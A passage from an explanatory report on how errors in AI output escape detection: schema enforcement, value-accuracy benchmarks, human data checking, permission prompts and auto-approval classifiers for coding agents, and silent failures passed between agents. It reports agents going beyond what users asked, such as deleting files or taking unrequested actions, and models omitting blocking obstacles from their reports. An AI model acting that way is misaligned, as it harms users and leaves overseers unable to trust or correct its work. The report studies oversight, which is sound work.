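This keeps letters out of a field for amounts. But after the model writes 1840, the rules allow either a decimal point or another zero, so it can still produce €1,840.00 or €18,400.00, depending on how it read the page.

Constrained decoding can hide an error that a schema check would otherwise catch. Suppose the schema allows only euros, dollars and pounds, but an invoice is in Swiss francs. The model gives francs a probability of 97%, euros 2%, dollars 0.6% and pounds 0.4% (invented numbers). Without constrained decoding, it would almost certainly write francs, and the schema check would reject the record. With constrained decoding, the software discards francs, and the probability of euros rises to 0.02/0.03, or 67%. The record then passes with the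 wrong currency. The company could prevent this by adding "other" to the list.

### A transfer in the wrong direction

Suppose the furniture supplier has a savings account and a payments account at the same bank. Its accountant asks an AI agent to move €5,000 from savings to payments before the wages go out on Friday. The agent sends this request to the bank's API:

```json
{
  "from_account": "40018827",
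  "to_account": "40018835",
  "amount": 5000.00,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The savings account is 40018835, so the agent has swapped the sender and the recipient. The request still satisfies every type and range rule. Both account numbers have the right length, the amount is positive and below the supplier's limit, and the currency is on the list. A human reviewer won't see anything odd either, unless she knows which account is which.

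Rules of this kind apply to each field separately. If two fields have the same rule, any request that passes will also pass with their values swapped, however strict the rule is. The supplier could allow transfers only out of the savings account, but then it couldn't move money back into savings.

Checks that use other information may not catch the error. Both accounts belong to the supplier, and the payments account holds €6,000, which covers the transfer. The transfer leaves €1,000, and on Friday the bank refuses to pay the wages. This failure is obvious, but it comes days later and looks like a problem with wages, so someone has to trace it back to the transfer. If the payments account had held €50,000, people might not have noticed the error.

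Few figures exist for how often well-formed API calls contain wrong values. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports that output which other software could not read caused nearly 38% of the task failures observed in working agent systems, more than any other cause. Typical examples were broken JSON and missing fields. These failures are easy to notice, but a count of observed failures will tend to leave out those that nobody noticed, such as a swapped transfer.

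Mulian and colleagues built 15 tools to find such problems. One compares the agent's output with the information it received and flags details that the agent shortened, changed or invented. It could catch an amount changed from €5,000 to €50,000, but it would probably miss the account number swap because both numbers appear in the input.

### How many values are wrong

Tests of data extraction provide better evidence because researchers can compare each value with an answer key. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. The texts came from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF documents and 115 recorded meetings. The researchers measured value accuracy, the share of values in the answer key that a model reproduced exactly and in the right place. They averaged it over records, giving more weight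 to those with complex schemas.

| | Text | Images (PDF documents) | Audio (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value accuracy | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 23.7% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) |
| That model's valid outputs | 97.2% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4's value accuracy | 82.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4's valid outputs | 99.9% | 92.0% | 86.9% |

Nearly all outputs were valid when the source was text, but a smaller share was valid for the other two source types. An invalid output counts as having no correct values, so value accuracy reflects both invalid outputs and wrong values. Dividing it by the share of valid outputs estimates the accuracy of the valid outputs alone. By this estimate, GLM-4.7 still got about 15% of the values wrong in its valid outputs on text, and Gemini-2.5-Flash got about 72% wrong on meetings.

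The column headings can mislead, because the models did not see images or hear audio. They received transcripts that people had made or checked, so the scores exclude errors in reading scans or recognising speech. The meetings were probably hardest because their transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages and speakers rarely state a fact in the exact words of the answer key.

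Not every mismatch is a real error. One model changed a target market of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which is wrong, but another only wrote "First of December" where the answer key had "December 1st". Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 46.4% on the meetings when given partial credit for shared words, about twice its value accuracy. A person would understand either version of the date, but a program that sorts deadlines may accept only one format.

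Small error rates add up when a record has many fields. If each value is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an invoice record with forty fields is entirely right only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 got the whole record exactly right for 48.6% of the text questions.

Ferguson and colleagues used a stricter count. They tested six models on 35 PDFs in five domains, one of which was sports results. In that domain, 27 of 30 outputs (90%) were valid, but the models passed only 45 of 360 checks (12.5%), with 12 fields checked in each of five documents for each model. One field can be a whole list of athletes with their results, and it can fail because of how the list is arranged even if most of the values are right, so 12.5% is not the share of individual values that were right. Leaving out the invalid outputs raises the pass rate only to about 14%.

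The same test included company financial reports with a 369-field schema, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. A company would notice this failure at once, unlike a wrong race time in a valid file.

In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had people correct an AI's output directly. They collected real requests to extract data from web pages, had GPT-5-nano, a small model, answer some of them again, and discarded any answer that did not fit its schema. Three of the researchers then checked the values in 100 of the remaining answers against the pages. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), removed another 44 and added 23. Only 23 of the 100 answers needed no edits.

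The 31.7% probably overstates the share of wrong facts, because the researchers also replaced paraphrases with the page's own wording. But they started from the AI's answers and may have missed some errors, as people often do when they review an AI's suggestion. The researchers did not report how often they disagreed with one another.

Brach and colleagues also compared GPT-5-nano's answers with the original ones written by other models. In the fields that appeared in both, about 74% of the values differed. Many of these differences were trivial, such as "NA" instead of an empty field. An AI judge estimated from a sample that about 19% of the differences were substantive, for example a different person, number or date. That would be about 14% of all values in the shared fields, and in most of these cases at least one of the two answers was presumably wrong.

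### Do newer models make fewer value errors?

Newer models are better at following a schema. Most of the original requests in the ScrapeGraphAI collection went to GPT-4o-mini, and the share of valid outputs fell from 98% to 20% for schemas with seven or more levels of nesting. In a later test with different pages, 98% of GPT-5.6's outputs fitted schemas that deep, but only 84% fitted the 32 schemas ranked most complex by a score that combines several features.

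The values show less sign of progress. On the 100 pages whose answers people had corrected, all of GPT-5.6's outputs fitted their schemas, but their values scored 0.60 for similarity to the corrected answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 and GPT-5-nano 0.64. GPT-5-nano may not have been the most accurate, because the corrected answers began as its drafts and kept much of its wording. For text, the scores measure similarity of wording, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the values were right.

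In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, overall value accuracy was 78.3% for GPT-4.1, 76.9% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for GPT-5.4. But the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have held back the newer ones. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer errors.

### What enforcement changes

Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the meetings with and without schema enforcement. The last column divides value accuracy by the share of valid outputs.

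| | Valid outputs | Value accuracy | Value accuracy in valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Value accuracy rose for the two Gemini models almost entirely because more of their outputs were valid. Among valid outputs, value accuracy barely changed for any of the three models.

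Constrained decoding should make every output valid, but in practice it doesn't always. Ferguson and colleagues found that schema enforcement lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. AI companies support only some schema features, and all three in the test rejected the résumé schema. A model can also reach its length limit before filling in every required field. The effect varied by task. With enforcement, GPT-5.2's pass rate on research papers rose from 6% to 51%, while GPT-5's on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%.

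Enforcement can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. In *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), models extracted data from 995 e-mails about office matters such as sick leave and equipment loans. With the schema only in its instructions, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 433 records exactly right and produced one unusable record. With enforcement, every record was usable but only 364 were exactly right. GPT-4o's faulty records rose from 473 to 555, and 98% of those 555 contained a wrong value. Enforcement reduced faulty records from 790 to 605 for a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which had often left out fields.

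AI wrote the e-mails, and a difference in wording could count as a wrong value, so these error rates may not apply to real mail. Still, if a company turns on enforcement and its format errors disappear, that doesn't necessarily mean its data has become more accurate.

### Values that software can copy

Ordinary software can fill in some values without AI. In Microsoft's shift-log prototype, a model wrote the whole summary. Every summary was valid JSON, but none met the data contract. The developers checked each field and found that more than half of the values, including times, entry numbers and severity levels, already existed in the log. In the new version, software copies these values, and the model only makes judgments such as which section an entry belongs in. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

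The share of summaries that met the contract rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so some sections were empty. A reader could not tell whether nothing had happened or the software had lost something. The developers changed the software to state what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This and similar fixes raised the share to 100%.

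The test used 15 artificial logs and checked whether the required content was there, not whether the model's judgments were right. Copying also can't prevent every error. The furniture supplier could have its software fill in the two account numbers, but the AI would still have to work out from the accountant's request which account the money should come from.

### How well people check data

A person can compare each value with the source, but people often do this badly. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering data from 30 sheets. One group typed the data once. Another typed it and then compared it with the sheets by eye (visual checking). The third typed it twice, and the computer flagged any differences (double entry).

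Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked visually got the wrong result for a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, sometimes off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

These students were checking their own typing, whereas a reviewer of AI output checks someone else's work. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues came closer to that situation by planting errors in data the researchers had already entered. Thirty-eight students each checked 680 entries against paper sheets. The study tested visual checking, double entry, and a method in which one person reads the sheet aloud while another looks at the screen.

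| Method | Students | Average errors left in 680 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.4 |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.1 |
| Double entry | 19 | 0.5 |

Visual checking was significantly worse than double entry. The difference between visual checking and reading aloud was not statistically significant, but only seven students read aloud, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Johnson and colleagues do not report how many errors they planted, so the catch rates can't be calculated. If they planted 40, visual checking caught about 69% and double entry about 99%.

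Everyone checked the same kind of data, so the large differences come from the method. Visual checking relies on a person to notice each discrepancy, and she can easily skim a row of figures. Reading aloud makes her consider every entry. With double entry, the computer makes the comparison, so she doesn't have to notice anything. People may therefore miss errors more because of how they check data than because figures are hard to read. However, neither experiment compared data with prose, and both used students who had no stake in the results.

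With double entry, the clerk would type in the chair invoice's details from the scanned page, and the computer would compare them with the AI's record. To save time, the company could limit this to the amount and the supplier's bank account, where an error costs the most.

Having the clerk type these values for every invoice would also matter, because people in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong figures when reporting an error meant extra work. With double entry, the clerk does the same typing whether the AI was right or wrong, so she saves no work by letting an error pass.

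### AI extraction with a human check

Human checking of AI-extracted data has done better in at least one large comparison with ordinary practice. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, must copy many details from published papers into tables. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by a version of Claude and verified by a person with data handled entirely by people, in six reviews then under way. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

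| | AI with a human check | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Items handled correctly | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Available values extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The difference in accuracy is small but statistically significant if the items are independent. Errors may well cluster in difficult papers, though, which would make the difference less certain. The rates of major errors were too close to tell apart. Using the AI also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

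These results don't contradict the experiments on visual checking. They show that a checked AI can match people, who also make many errors, but not that the checkers caught most of the AI's errors. To show that, we would need Claude's error rate before the check. After the check, 9.0% of the items were wrong. If 12% had been wrong at first, the checkers would have caught a quarter of the errors, and if 30% had been, they would have caught 70%. The reviewers also presumably knew the subject better than students who copy figures from a form. A company that replaces its clerks with an AI and one reviewer may therefore have no more errors than before, even if the reviewer misses many of the AI's errors.

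Another limitation is that the answer key may contain human errors. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, an earlier version of the paper, describes it as "enhanced human data extraction". A similar trial of Claude Sonnet 4.6 will face a related problem. According to its plan, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), an expert will examine only the items on which the two methods disagree, so the expert will miss any mistake that both methods make.

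Missing items were the most common error in both of Gartlehner and colleagues' groups. When either group did record a value, it was right about 99% of the time. A schema could reject records with empty fields, but an empty field is often correct because many papers don't report every detail. Requiring a value would block correct records or lead the AI to invent values. A program can't distinguish a value the paper never reported from one that the AI and its reviewer both missed, because both appear as an empty field.

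## Approving commands before they run

A company can usually still correct a record or a code change after a person has reviewed it. There is less opportunity to correct what an AI agent does when it works directly on a computer, because each step may change something immediately. Many agents therefore wait for a person's permission before taking certain steps.

Suppose the furniture supplier asks a coding agent to free up space on the computer that runs its invoice program. The agent writes commands for the shell, a program that carries out typed instructions, and proposes this one:

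```
rm -r build
```

The command would delete the folder "build" and everything in it. The agent's software shows the supplier's programmer a permission prompt with the command, which she can accept or refuse. If she accepts, the shell deletes the folder, and the agent receives the result and chooses its next step. If she refuses, the agent has to find another way or ask her what to do. She can often also tell the software to stop asking about commands of this kind.

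The folder "build" holds files that the computer can recreate in a minute. If the agent had written "invoices" instead, the prompt would have looked almost the same, and the shell would have deleted the supplier's records. Somebody would probably notice the loss, but without a backup they could not recover the records.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often people refuse dangerous commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an AI classifier that decides which commands to block.

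Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

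| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the two checks did not fail independently. Together they stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The dependence explains only part of why the gain was so small. If the misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, instead of 6, and the total would still have been only 90.5%.

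Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers may have grown tired, or they may have learned from dozens of harmless prompts to expect another one. But testers who clicked quickly probably reached more prompts, so part of the drop may have occurred because they gave more of the late answers.

Rarity alone probably doesn't explain such a low catch rate. Radiologists in the clinic still found 70% of the cancers when cancer was rare. But they were experts with real patients, while the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose. A tester who understood the danger might have approved the command anyway, so testers may have recognised more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands they caught.

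Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if users let Claude work longer without interruption. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were good at recognizing dangerous commands or just inclined to refuse. It also does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones its engineers had used to develop the classifier, the 89% figure would be too high.

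Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how an earlier version of the classifier performed on real work. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

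Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but an AI model judged the harm, and people may use manual approval and auto mode for different kinds of work.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

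Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude describes in prose. The contrast suggests that people examine prose critically but approve commands with little scrutiny.

Neither figure measures what share of the faulty commands or plans users caught, because nobody knows how many were faulty. If 2% of the commands were harmful, users could have refused all of those and a few harmless ones and still approved 97%. If 60% of the plans needed changes, users who rejected 39% would have missed at least a third of the faulty ones.

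OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a separate AI reviewer handled them and approved 713, or 99%. That is an even larger share than Claude Code's users approve, yet the reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

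People also refuse plans and commands for different reasons. The supplier's programmer might reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has just remembered a requirement. A plan can determine hours of work, so it is worth taking a minute to improve it, while a command may be one small step among hundreds. A fair comparison would plant the same fault, such as deleting the invoices folder, in plans for some people and in commands for others. Both groups would see faults equally often and have the same time to decide.

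### Who reads the prompts

People can't catch a problem in a permission prompt they don't read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true picture may be worse. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

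Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People therefore review fewer commands, and they catch few of the dangerous ones they do see. Auto mode reduces human review further, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default mode on every plan in newer versions.

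People who review fewer approval requests may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they sometimes interrupt, redirect or stop an agent, and 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The programmer might ignore most prompts but still step in when she sees the agent heading for the wrong folder.

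### What the prompt leaves out

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, so careful reading isn't always enough. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and create new ones. `make clean` runs whatever cleaning instructions the project contains. The command looks the same in a project where those instructions delete only the build folder as in one where they delete the source code and its history.

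*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports involved both problems). Unread prompts thus seem a more common problem than uninformative ones, although people may stop reading partly because the prompts give so little information.

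Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and gives an AI approver a list of the command's effects. If the approver refuses, the system restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool would delete or overwrite an important file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, although it used an OpenAI model as its classifier. The high catch rate in Anthropic's experiment may therefore not extend to commands whose text does not reveal the danger.

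The new system also blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. People might also do better if they saw a list of the files about to disappear, but Wu and colleagues tested only AI approvers.

### Independent studies of people supervising agents

People have caught much larger shares of unwanted actions in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, such as booking a ride to the airport, and 7 of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those 7 and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.8.

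Some approvals of extra actions were not mistakes. About 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Reducing the number of harmless prompts did not help. In a second group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions and left people to decide on the other 10, including all 7 extra ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the extra actions, slightly less than the people who saw every action. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan could not establish why. These participants felt about as much in control as the others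 did.

People who expect danger may catch more of it but also refuse more harmless commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, and players missed about a third of those across some 40,000 games. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but they also blocked 45% of requests to delete old build files, which resemble the supplier's harmless `rm -r build`. About 35% of players caught every dangerous command, but only 21% of players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless ones.

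The players caught nearly five times as large a share of dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. The players knew what to look for and saw dangerous commands constantly, whereas the testers had no warning and each saw only one. The commands and the people also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from expectations. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the code review experiments, where people found more flaws when the researchers asked them to look for security problems.

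Agents that browse the web produce a different kind of output, often a prose answer with a record of the steps behind it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge such answers, half of which were wrong. Each person used the ordinary record for some tasks and, for others, an improved display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

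Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. Judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, and the small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The new display helped people find errors faster. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

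In the group's earlier experiments, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In one task, the agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six attempts, it could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer either.

### How supervision breaks down

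In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted fault that the automatic checks missed. People found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

They rarely accepted the code without looking at it. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those 65 they only repeated a supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work. In 35 cases their own checks produced evidence of the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more faults in other ways.

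In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A person first has to think of testing a refund, just as a reviewer of the supplier's price function has to think of testing an order for −4 chairs.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore give a company little warning of missed faults.

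Feedback may help more. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since everyone completed the rounds in sequence.

People also seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people using an agent that usually works well would quickly lose the caution that its last failure caused.

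### When to keep a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. Anthropic also concedes in its earlier article that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

This advice may still be sound even though people caught only 5.2% of what the classifier missed, because the testers met one dangerous command without warning in the middle of routine work. Someone who knows that the next command could delete customer records, and has only that command to consider, may examine it much more closely. There is also some evidence that people can make up for an agent's weaknesses. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents on websites with manipulative designs and found that human oversight helped the agents avoid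 being manipulated, although people on their own often fell for the designs out of habit.

The furniture supplier could leave routine commands to a classifier and require its programmer's approval for any command that might change the invoices folder. The approval prompt could list the affected files, and she could confirm that a backup exists before she approves the command. She would then see a few prompts a month instead of dozens a day. Anthropic's experiment did not test this arrangement, so its 5.2% figure is a poor guide to how many of the classifier's misses she would catch.

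## Errors passed from one AI agent to another

A permission prompt at least gives a person the chance to refuse. When one AI agent passes its work to another, there may be no prompt. The second agent reads what the first one wrote and continues the task.

### What happens at a handoff

Suppose the company that received the chair invoice uses three agents. One reads invoices, another prepares payments and a third keeps the spending forecast. The scan has a smudge near the decimal point, so the first agent writes that the total "appears to be €18,400.00, but the decimal point is hard to read".

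Software then copies this sentence into the second agent's context, which is the text a model works from to produce its output. The context also holds the agent's instructions and the results from its tools, but not the scanned page. The second agent fills in a payment record with the supplier, the amount and the due date. The record has no field for uncertainty, so the warning is lost. The third agent reads the record and updates the forecast with an amount that looks as certain as any other.

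Only the first agent misread anything, and it flagged its reading as uncertain. Fixed fields make a handoff easier for a machine to check, but they drop any remark that doesn't fit a field. The company could add a field for uncertainty, or pass on a link to the scan so that later agents can check it.

Wu describes a real chain of this kind in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. One job uses AI every night to extract ideas from about 290 notes and combine them into a digest for the user. A malformed character in a note cut one request short, and the server rejected it with an error message. A program wrote that message to the same channel as its results, so the system stored the error text in place of the extracted ideas. The model that wrote the digest then looked for a theme in the error messages and produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face,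 a company that hosts AI models. The user received it as a routine digest.

This failure produced an error message at first, but a program saved the message as data, so the failure was no longer reported. According to Wu, the most important fix was a single redirection symbol that sent error messages to a separate channel.

The explanation for an error can also get lost as programs pass it along. The same assistant failed to produce an evening digest two days in a row because a backup AI provider's free quota had run out. The provider gave this reason in its reply, but each of three programs passed on less of the explanation than it had received, and the operator's alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

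Sometimes a program acts on an agent's output even though nobody intended a handoff. An agent in Wu's system wrote "task complete" in a file it used for notes. Another program treated any text in that file as a signal to start a mode in which the model answered every message with a code word. The software then removed the code word, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. A person who read the note would have seen nothing wrong with it.

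The first agent's report may also omit a sign of trouble. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. If an agent can't open the purchase order and reports only that it has processed the invoice, the next agent has no reason to look for the order.

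### How errors add up over many steps

Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do over the many fields of a record. Let e be the chance that a step introduces an error that no check catches. The chance that k steps in a row avoid such an error is

(1 − e)^k

With 20 steps and an error rate of 2% per step, 67% of runs have no errors. Halving the error rate to 1% raises the share of runs without errors to 82%. The company could do this with a model that makes half as many errors, or with a check at each step that catches half of them.

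The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but some tasks are harder than others. If half the tasks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 4% per step, the average would still be 2%, but 72% of the runs would be error-free. Errors that cluster in difficult tasks therefore affect fewer runs than the formula predicts.

It also assumes that later agents never repair an error. Suppose instead that each step has a chance s of repairing work that is already wrong. The chance that the work is wrong after k steps is then

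e / (e + s) × [1 − (1 − e − s)^k]

With an error rate of 2% and a repair rate of 10%, the result is wrong after 20 steps in 15% of runs, compared with 33% without repair. After 100 steps, the gap widens to 17% with repair and 87% without. Even a modest ability to notice inherited errors can therefore help more than a slightly lower error rate.

There is some evidence that later steps filter out errors. In the test of tools that write clinical notes, only about a fifth of the transcript errors carried over into the note, although many of the others may have concerned things that the note left out. In Wu's system, an AI criticises the previous day's output each day. It caught an invented claim, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

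Later agents can spoil correct work too. *MAESTRO* includes a system in which one agent carries out the steps of a plan and another revises the plan. In some runs, the first agent found the right answer, but the second kept rejecting it until time ran out.

The repair rate also depends on the information available to the later agent. The forecasting agent receives only a supplier and a total, so it can't work out the price per chair and probably has almost no chance of repairing this error.

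More frequent checks do not necessarily leave fewer wrong results. If each of 20 steps has a 2% error rate and the agents repair nothing, a check that catches half the errors at every step leaves 18% of the runs wrong. A single check at the end that catches half of the wrong results leaves 17%. But the final check has to detect the error after several agents have rewritten it, and by then a payment based on it may have gone out. Partnership on AI recommends controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control can catch every issue.

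### How many failures are silent

*MAESTRO* ran 12 multi-agent systems and classified their failures. About 75% of the failures gave no error signal. Missing or vague details accounted for 48% of all failures and wrong facts for 28%. Another 16% were empty answers, and most of the rest were software errors or timeouts.

The 75% is a share of failures, not of all runs. On average, a design specialised for looking up information answered 71% of questions correctly, and a more general design that plans first answered 48%. If three-quarters of each design's failures were silent, about 22% of the first design's runs and 39% of the second's would have failed silently.

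*MAESTRO* does not count empty answers as silent failures, presumably because a person would notice one at once. A program might store the blank and continue, in which case about 91% of the failures would be silent. But a program that checks answers against a schema could reject some of the incomplete answers that *MAESTRO* counts as silent. The share of silent failures therefore depends on what receives the output as well as on the agents.

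These figures may not apply to current systems. The models were small or are now old, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. When other AI judges sorted the same failures, they often disagreed about the type. The finding that most failures were silent is more reliable than the exact percentage. Newer models probably fail less often on the same questions, but a larger share of their remaining failures could be silent if, like coding agents, they fix the loud ones.

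Wu's study gives more detail about how silent failures come to light, but it covers only one system. Its 22 incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which compare its state with written rules. Wu assessed 15 of the incidents and judged that the governance checks already in place could not have prevented any of them, although they could have given a partial warning in two. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 cases.

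The first result sounds worse than it is because Wu studied only incidents in which all the automatic indicators had stayed green, which excluded any failure that the checks prevented. In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure involved something that no check had ever covered. In addition, 67 existing checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this after breaking a rule on purpose and finding that the new check for it did not respond.

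People discovered about 70% of the silent failures from the assistant's output, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. This figure is a poor guide to other systems because the operator may have been unusually attentive, as Wu warns, and because the operator and an AI classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. People could discover these failures only because the assistant sent its output to a person. If it had sent the invented crisis to a program that trades stocks, nobody would have had a digest to check.

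### Detecting silent failures automatically

Software can search the record of a run for signs of failure. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected 4,275 runs of a three-agent stock market assistant and 894 runs of a nine-agent research and writing assistant. They labelled a run anomalous if it left the path experts expected, used any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. They trained detectors on features such as the number of steps, the running time and the amount of text.

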